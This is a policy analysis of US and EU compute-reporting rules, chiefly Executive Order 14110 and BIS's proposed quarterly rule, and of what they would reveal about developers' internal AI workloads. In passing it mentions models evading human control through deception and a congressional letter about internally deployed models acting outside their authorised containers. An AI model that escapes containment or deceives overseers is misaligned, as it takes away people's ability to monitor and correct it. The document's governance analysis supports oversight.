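# Government Compute Reporting Rules as Precedents for Disclosing Internal AI Workloads

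## What compute reports measure and what counts as an internal workload

In a compute report, an AI developer states how much computing power it uses or holds. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer knows roughly how much computation it will require well before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Governments that wanted to identify the most powerful models therefore used the amount of training computation. The United States ordered developers to report it in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union included its own reporting duty in the AI Act. Some US states have since passed laws about the models that developers use in-house, and a few companies have published figures on how they divide their computing power.

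Most of these rules concern making a model. They are also precedents for the wider question of whether a developer should disclose its internal workloads (all the computing jobs it runs for its own purposes), and to whom.

### The units

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a step on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions. The 2023 US order also counted integer operations. Multiplying two lists of three numbers pair by pair and adding the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or five operations in total.

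Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, somewhat below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk.

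A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by a fast network, and its rating is the number of operations per second it could perform at most. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, take 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second as the peak speed of one Nvidia H800 chip. Ten thousand of them make a cluster rated at roughly 10^19. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other; Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training achieves between 15% and 35% of it. Their method for getting from operations to money comes down to this:

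chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

At 25% of peak, the model above needs about 6.7 million chip-hours. That would take 28 days on the cluster of 10,000 chips and cost about $13.5 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. The same rule of thumb gives two operations per parameter per token, so a 500-token answer from the example model takes about 10^14 operations. A billion such answers a day for sixty days take 6 × 10^24, as much as the training run. A reporting threshold (the quantity above which a duty to report applies) that counts only training compute leaves out all of this inference.

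### The kinds of internal workload

Five kinds of job account for most of what a developer runs for itself.

| Workload | What happens | Is it training? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Researchers train smaller or partial models to test an idea before committing to a large run | Mostly yes, though of models that nobody will release |
| Final training run | The chips produce the version of a model that the developer releases | Yes |
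| Generation of training data | An existing model writes or filters material for a later model to learn from | No, it is inference |
| Evaluation | A model works through tests so that staff can measure its abilities and its safety | No, it is inference |
| Inference by staff and agents | Employees, and AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use a model for coding and research | No |

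Developers also train complete models that they never release, and they run models that monitor other models for misuse. Some chips sit idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reports on compute use, gives idle compute its own category, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Training and inference are harder to separate than they appear in the table. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards the better ones. The attempts, called rollouts, are inference, but they are run only to train the model. Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as internal inference. Denain and Wu count everything after the main training phase, including reinforcement learning, as part of the final training run. Two developers reporting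 honestly could therefore classify the same chip-hours differently, and the choice matters more as developers do more reinforcement learning.

Customer traffic is similarly hard to classify. Answering a paying customer is external work, but if the developer then trains on the answer, the same computation also helps build its next model. Dean and Larsen would label that part of customer inference separately. They would also have the developer's logs link each agent to the jobs it launches, since an agent that starts an experiment creates two workloads, its own inference and the experiment.

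### How a developer's compute divides

Companies rarely publish the split. The fullest estimate for a leading developer is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. Those gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years and so put research at $2 billion for 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research, Epoch combined the two as $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for each model OpenAI released in the period, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the o-series reasoning models.

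Those final runs cost about $500 million, which is a tenth of the spending on R&D compute and around 7% of the $6.8 billion total. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that stayed inside the company. The estimate does not break down the spending among these uses.

The inputs are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter's figures are projections, and the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The two-year guess has only a modest effect on the result. Final runs would have made up 12% of R&D if research compute had been $1 billion, and 8% if it had been $3 billion.

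Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was a special case. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. The sample is small and the estimates have wide error bars, but at all three companies final runs made up less than half of R&D compute spending.

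Denain and Wu also warn that these are shares of spending, and that shares of operations could differ. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting than final runs do. If final runs took 10% of the money but used the chips twice as efficiently as everything else, they would account for about 18% of the operations. The choice of unit also determines whether idle chips count, since they add to spending and chip-hours but not to operations.

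Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, covers a more recent year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27% of that. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, took up to another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. This figure is the better sourced of the two, since a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors, but it is also less detailed. The $5.93 billion includes final training runs, failed experiments and engineers' coding agents, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split among them.

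Compute spending has also grown far beyond the totals in the 2024 breakdown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times its 2024 total. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. It is not known whether final runs still take a tenth of R&D at this scale. None of these figures isolates inference by staff and agents, which may well have changed most since 2024.

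### Run, hardware and use

A report can describe a model's training run, the hardware that a company holds, or what that hardware is doing. For the cluster of 10,000 chips, a report on the run would give 6 × 10^24 operations for one model, while a report on the hardware would give one cluster rated at 10^19 operations per second. The run takes 28 days, so the cluster could complete thirteen such runs in a year. An official with both reports would still not know how the company used the cluster for the other eleven months of the year.

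If a regulator sees only final training runs, it can record a decline in compute even when total development compute has risen. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, because the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

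Hardware is the easiest of the three for outsiders to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations. Drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, it estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. Epoch has also estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Such a total sets an upper limit on the work a company can run but is little evidence of which work it chooses to run. The company using the hardware also may not own it. OpenAI owned hardly any AI compute in 2024 and rented from Microsoft, so a reporting duty on owners would have required Microsoft to report the rented hardware.

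A report on use divides a period's chip-hours among kinds of work. In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen, 64% goes to R&D that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% sits idle, and small shares go to safety research, misuse monitoring and customer traffic that feeds back into training. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this breakdown the allocation and the hardware the inventory, and argues that nobody can verify the allocation without the inventory. An auditor has to confirm that the known chips are doing what the company claims and that the company has no undisclosed chips. If Lifland is right, reports on use cannot be reliable without a duty to report hardware, even if hardware reports reveal little on their own.

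The 2023 executive order required companies to report on training runs and hardware, and the AI Act mainly covers training runs. Disclosure of use has so far been left to state laws, which cover it in part, and to companies that volunteer it.

### Why outsiders ask about use, and who might receive the answer

A developer can keep a finished model in-house. A few people with access could then put many copies of it to work on something nobody else inside or outside the company knows about. Neither an old report on the training run nor a count of chips would reveal what they were doing. Dean and Larsen list "internal conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about" among the risks that would remain even under their scheme.

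The conditions for this hypothetical conspiracy are ordinary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model it has no plans to release. The public knows about the model because Anthropic chose to mention it. That same month, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to Anthropic figures in Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

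Outsiders have little information about companies' internal use of AI beyond what the companies choose to disclose. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive in September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not answered a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that evidence on the automation of AI research also depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the main public data, scores on capability tests, may not reflect the actual extent of automation, and proposes metrics to fill the gap.

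A report on compute use could go to a regulator, the company's own board, an outside auditor, investors or the public, and one document may serve several of them. Anthropic's prospectus, which runs to 335 pages according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, is in effect a compute report for investors, but it is filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and anyone can read it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, offered figures on compute allocation to the public, third parties and governments. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish figures that an auditor has checked, at first through the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires of large developers, and later through financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect this to involve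 the board indirectly, because directors and the chief executive would start checking the published figures once their names were behind them.

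## The reporting duties in the 2023 US executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on private companies. Companies building the largest models had to report on them, and anyone holding a large computing cluster had to report the hardware. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) specifies exact quantities of compute but is much less precise about which models it was meant to cover.

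### Which models the order covered

The reporting duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". A dual-use foundation model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its training data is broad, and it generally learns by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
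- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities against many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using the dangerous abilities.

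The definition did not require release, so it also covered models that developers kept in-house. The last condition, on performance, was awkward because the duty to report began when a company was still planning a model, and nobody can measure a model's performance before training it. Officials could, however, apply the compute thresholds at that stage.

### What companies had to report

Developers had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects. The first was any current or planned activity related to training, developing or producing these models, including the physical and digital security around the training process. The second was who owned and possessed the model weights (the learned parameters needed to run a copy of the model) and how the company protected them.

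The last subject was red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Companies had to report the results, along with what they had done to improve them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. As worded, this duty did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had done none in those areas had no results to report.

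The order's phrase about activities "related to" training and development is broad enough that officials could have asked about the experiments and generated data behind a covered model. It is a poor fit for everyday inference by staff and agents, because a company using a finished model to write its software is not training or producing a model, unless the software is for the next covered model. The government would therefore have learned from the reports that an unreleased model existed, who held its weights and how it performed on certain tests, but not how many copies the company was running or what it was using them for.

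A separate duty covered hardware. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This duty did not depend on building models, so for rented hardware it would most naturally have fallen on the owner.

### The interim thresholds

The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, the duties applied to:

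- any model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model whose training used mainly biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, and more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with its machines in a single datacenter, network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

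The example model from the previous section, at 6 × 10^24 operations, would have needed about 17 times as much training compute to reach the general threshold. Its cluster of 10,000 chips had about a tenth of the reportable capacity. The model and cluster thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a cluster exactly at the limit, running at 25% of its peak, would take 46 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer who trained for three months instead could use a cluster half that size, and would then have to report the model but not the hardware.

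These thresholds were high for 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, calculated that the general threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It also cited a Time report that an administration official had said the threshold was set to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and it fits poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Morrison Foerster noted that the thresholds apply to "any model", while the disclosures concern only dual-use foundation models, and supposed that any model over a threshold automatically counts as one. That is doubtful for biological models, because a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of genetic data would pass 10^23 operations without having "tens of billions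 of parameters" or, arguably, broad training data.

The cluster threshold was ambiguous too. Morrison Foerster put it at around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. That figure, from Nvidia, assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it, the peak is half as high and the threshold is about 100,000 chips. The order did not specify which figure to use, so two companies with the same hardware could have reached opposite conclusions about whether they had to report it.

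Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the limits. Nvidia had already designed chips to fall just under an export restriction. A company could also avoid reporting a cluster by dividing its machines between two sites, because the rule covered only machines in a single datacenter.

### The powers behind the duty

A president can impose duties on private companies only with power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get industry to produce what the military needed. The order did not say which provision of the Act it was using. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI inferred from the order's wording and later official statements that it relied mainly on section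 705.

Section 705 lets the president, or an agency acting for him, demand information and reports, require companies to keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. In principle, the government could have inspected a developer's own records of its computing jobs as well as sending a questionnaire.

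Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces, on conviction, a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, since renting the 10,000-chip cluster at $2 per chip-hour costs that much every half hour. An executive might worry more about the prison term and the courts. The government can ask a federal court to order compliance with the Act. If a company ignores a subpoena and then a court order enforcing it, the court can punish it for contempt, and section 705 sets no maximum for that punishment.

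Section 705 also protects the information companies report. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to report. Developers could therefore describe a planned training run without alerting competitors, but nobody outside government could see whether a report was complete or whether officials had acted on it.

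### Whether the Act could carry an AI rule

Opponents attacked the legal basis before the first deadline. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) described a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against using emergency powers to collect this information. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced a suit for government records on why the administration had invoked the Act. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a lawmaker argued that Congress had chosen not to authorise the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Chilson (2024), in *Chilson Testimony*, accepted that the president had authority for many of the order's other instructions, but told a House committee that section 4.2 misused the Act.

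Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, makes the case most fully. Section 705 allows the president to collect information only to administer the Act, which exists to ensure the supply of goods and services critical to national defence. Past presidents used it for an oil pipeline, ventilators and vaccine supplies. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thinks the reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation. She expects a court would have looked for a concrete link between the reports and defence needs. It might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find unusually sweeping powers in a statute unless Congress clearly granted them.

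In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, BIS gave the government's reasons for requiring the reports. It said that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that larger models could improve their products. The government needed to know how many American companies could build such models, in case it had to stimulate production. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. It also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used these models to develop weapons.

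This reply is stronger than the objection allows. Mehra argues that the requirements rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but the passages she quotes in support come from the order's opening statement of purpose and principles. Section 4.2 concerns the security of training, possession of the weights, and tests for dangers such as biological weapons and software exploits. Mehra also thinks that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is fairly close to part of what section 4.2 did.

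However, the administration weakened its position by explaining the policy differently in public. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). That sounds like product safety regulation, which would be an unusual use of a defence supply law.

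The Institute for Law & AI considers the main public arguments against the order legally dubious, but finds this use of section 705 unusual. BIS had mostly used the power for one-off industry surveys and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, and an indefinite reporting duty was new. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more sceptical. They regard the information power as a minor administrative provision, meant for finding weak points in supply chains, and an unlikely basis for making companies submit their models to government vetting. Their argument is weaker against a survey than against the vetting scheme they were discussing, because handing over a model is a bigger demand than answering questions about it.

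No court settled the matter before President Trump revoked the order. As of mid-2024, the Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit challenging section 4.2.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it that month at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government* reports that she said companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety data. On January 29, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" and that companies must also report large clusters.

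Very little else is public. The fact sheet did not mention a survey, and eight months later the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the White House had apparently meant this survey. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, called it a pilot survey. BIS described the recipients as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. It did not disclose their names or number, and it published none of their answers.

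In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the lowest compute threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. That range is wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether the survey answers left the number unclear or BIS kept the estimate vague to protect the companies.

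The survey also depended on BIS knowing which companies to ask, so a company that had kept its plans quiet might never have received the questions. The quarterly rule that BIS proposed that September would have required companies to report without being asked.

### Reports from cloud providers

Section 4.2 set out a different plan for foreign developers who rent American computers. It drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to send the same information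 to the US provider, which would pass it on to Commerce.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, a training run counted only if it both required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's location, networking and speed conditions. The order also called for regulations on checking the identities of foreign customers who bought through resellers and keeping records of their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. By January 29, 2024, Commerce had proposed a rule on the training reports.

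A cloud provider's report is useful because officials can check a developer's own report against it. A developer can leave out a training run, and officials may have no reason to suspect the omission. The provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long because it bills for them. At the rates used in the previous section, 10^26 operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. If a provider recorded a rental of that size and the customer reported no large model, officials would know to question the customer. A developer who expected this comparison would also have less to gain from not reporting. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) had already recommended that the government track data centres able to produce frontier models and require identity checks on customers using large amounts of compute.

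The order only partly created this kind of check. Its cloud plan covered foreign customers, whom Commerce would have struggled to compel to report, so the provider might often have been the only source. For American developers on rented hardware, officials could have compared the developer's report with the cluster owner's, but the owner's report did not have to name the tenant. If a developer used its own data centres, officials would have had no outside provider's report to compare with the developer's.

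Billing records also cannot show whether a customer used its chip-hours for training or inference. But they do cover everything the customer ran, including failed experiments and agents working for staff. A developer could leave most of this out of its own report under section 4.2.

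## The quarterly reporting rule proposed in September 2024

BIS published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024, and took public comments for a month. Unlike the January survey, the rule would have required companies to report without being asked, every quarter, for as long as they kept training very large models or acquiring very large clusters. BIS never issued a final version, so there is no record of how companies would have complied. The draft is still detailed enough to assess how it would apply to developers' in-house work.

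### The reporting cycle

The duty covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law, and anyone located in the country. Universities and non-profit groups counted too. According to the Federal Register notice, they had to tell BIS about two "applicable activities":

- conducting any AI training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

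Notices would be due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would list everything the company planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, and BIS could keep sending them back until they were complete. If an answer was unclear, the company would have seven days to clarify it, though it could ask for more time.

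A company that stopped these activities would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. After that, it could have stayed silent until it had a new activity. For almost two years, BIS could therefore have distinguished a company that had stopped training from one that had only stopped reporting. Anyone who ignored the rule would have risked a formal legal demand and the usual penalties of the Defense Production Act, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce issues proposal to require reporting*.

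BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each a year, or about two weeks of one employee's time per quarter.

The draft also changed the order's definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single datacenter. A company that split its machines between two sites might have had to report them if the link was fast enough. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

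### What it takes to reach the thresholds

BIS specified that a cluster's peak speed meant its speed "without sparsity", which settled an ambiguity in the order. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post that compares AI chips, implies a peak of about 10^15 operations per second for one Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The more exact figure, without sparsity, is 9.89 × 10^14. The cluster threshold is therefore:

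10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

If the cluster achieves 40% of its peak, it reaches the threshold for a training run in about a month:

0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The run uses about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Utilisation of 40% is optimistic, and at the 25% assumed earlier, the same run takes 46 days.

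The draft did not state a numerical precision, and this matters as much as sparsity did. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if the threshold were read as referring to 8-bit operations, about 50,000 chips would have triggered a report. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, recommends counting every operation equally whatever its precision. This gives a consistent total for a training run, but it does not settle which of a chip's several peak speeds to use when rating a cluster.

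Clusters have since outgrown these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole site were used for one training run at 40% of its peak, it would pass 10^26 operations in just over four days, and it could complete about twenty such runs between quarterly notices.

### Three kinds of internal work

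The proposed rule plainly covered a model that a company trained above the threshold but never released, because the trigger was "conducting" the training run, regardless of any release, sale or customer. BIS would normally have learned of the model before training began. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" would have been covered if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations.

Companies would not have had to report smaller experiments, however many they ran, because the threshold applied to each run separately. Fifty experiments of 5 × 10^24 operations each would total two and a half times the threshold without triggering a notice. This is a large omission, since companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments", as You puts it in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

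The draft also did not make clear where one training run ended and another began. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 operations on the main phase of training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning some months later, the total would exceed the threshold but neither phase would alone, and the draft had no rule for adding them up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list exempt activities.

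CCIA also pointed BIS to the Frontier Model Forum's counting method, which leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all the compute a project uses. The Forum's method makes some sense for estimating how capable one model is, but it works badly for finding out what a developer is doing, since a failed branch can teach researchers what to try next.

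Heavy internal use of a finished model would not have triggered a notice either, because a model that only produces outputs is not learning from data. Rollouts in reinforcement learning probably would have counted, as part of the training process. Suppose a company trained one model above the threshold and then spent two years running tens of thousands of copies as research agents, on chips it already owned. It would report the training run, send seven emails confirming that it had no applicable activities, and then stop writing to BIS, even if it was using the agents more heavily by then.

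### How far the follow-up questions could have gone

Once a company had filed a notice, however, BIS could ask about much more than the reported activity. Its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. Three came from the executive order: training and development, possession of the model weights, and red-team results. BIS added the fourth, which covered other information about the models' safety and reliability, along with "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

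BIS kept the order's broad wording on training and development, so it could probably have asked about experiments and about AI agents working on the next large model. To ask about agents that wrote software for another product, or that a few employees used for their own purposes, BIS would have had to rely on the national security topic or on the words "may not be limited to".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wanted BIS to ask about internal work directly. MIRI (2024) suggested asking companies how they used AI models to speed up their own research, and what proportion of each cluster went to training and to inference. It thought the question about research fitted under the existing topics. It recommended adding an explicit topic for clusters that included their usage, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the open-ended wording.

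Under the proposed rule, BIS could have sent questions only after a company filed a notice, so a company that merely kept using an old model would never have received any. BIS also had no obligation to ask about internal use, and a later official could have stopped asking about it without telling anyone. Any questions had to serve the defence purposes of the Defense Production Act. The draft did not require companies to log how they used their chips, so even a cooperative company could have reported only what it happened to record.

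### What commenters wanted changed

Trade groups mostly objected to the frequency of reporting. CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked for reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only. All three thought the estimate of 333 hours per company was too low. The Chamber said a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, modelling, evaluation, business forecasting and legal teams.

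None of the three groups gave its own estimate. Even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, it would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at a company spending around $140 million on a single training run. SIIA's worry about start-ups is hard to accept for the same reason. CCIA more convincingly warned that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly. The groups were also right that the draft did not make clear whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still using.

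Safety organisations worried that quarterly notices would miss unexpected developments between filings. A company could file on April 15, decide a week later to train a new model, and finish a 29-day run before the end of May. Its next notice would be due on July 15, and if it took the full 30 days allowed to answer BIS's questions, its answers would arrive in mid-August at the earliest. MIRI proposed that companies report an unplanned run promptly, for example within one business week, partly so that they had no reason to start risky runs just after filing. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for the same one-week limit when a model showed unforeseen dangerous abilities. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS request extra reports between quarters.

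BIS could have reconciled these demands by asking for routine reports twice a year and immediate notice of anything unplanned, which would have meant less paperwork and faster warnings. Annual reports would also have needed a longer forecast, because a yearly report that looks six months ahead leaves half the year uncovered.

The two sides were closer on data security. BIS proposed to take notices by email, although they would describe some of the most valuable unreleased technology in the country. SIIA warned against encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, since anyone who broke into the inbox would get both. It wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated system with strict access controls. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. MIRI proposed tiers of secrecy, with the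 strictest for algorithms and details of how companies protect their weights, but insisted that sensitivity did not justify weak reporting. IAPS wanted BIS to pass safety-critical information to other organisations, which would have made the reports more useful but given more people the opportunity to leak them.

The proposed rule relied almost entirely on companies to describe their own work honestly. Chaudhry proposed checking their reports against a registry of large collections of chips. Chipmakers would report big sales, data centres would report what they held, and developers would state which hardware they had used for each run. He also wanted a confidential channel for employees to report directly to BIS, and IAPS made a similar suggestion. The employee channel might have been more useful than the registry for monitoring internal use, because a registry shows that the chips exist,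 while an engineer may notice a few thousand copies of a model running for a purpose not listed in any company plan.

### Training compute as a trigger

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting. It argued that compute is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with less of it can perform better and be more dangerous. It asked BIS to use performance thresholds instead, in line with draft guidance from the government's AI Safety Institute. It also thought the rule would burden open-source projects, where it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" a model.

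Later developments have strengthened the objection about compute. Epoch AI wrote *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* with policy staff at Google DeepMind, a developer that such rules would regulate. The paper compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that had extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-4o's main training phase did. The comparison is imperfect, because o1 also spent more compute on each answer and may not have started from GPT-4o.

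Developers can also leave much of the relevant compute outside the count. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and rules usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute. Under the BIS draft, a company would have had to report a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not the small student it then ran in thousands of copies. The US order also left out the compute used to generate training data, which the EU counts. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating data took about a quarter of the compute budget for the main training phase. Tools such as web search and coding software can also improve a finished model without further training.

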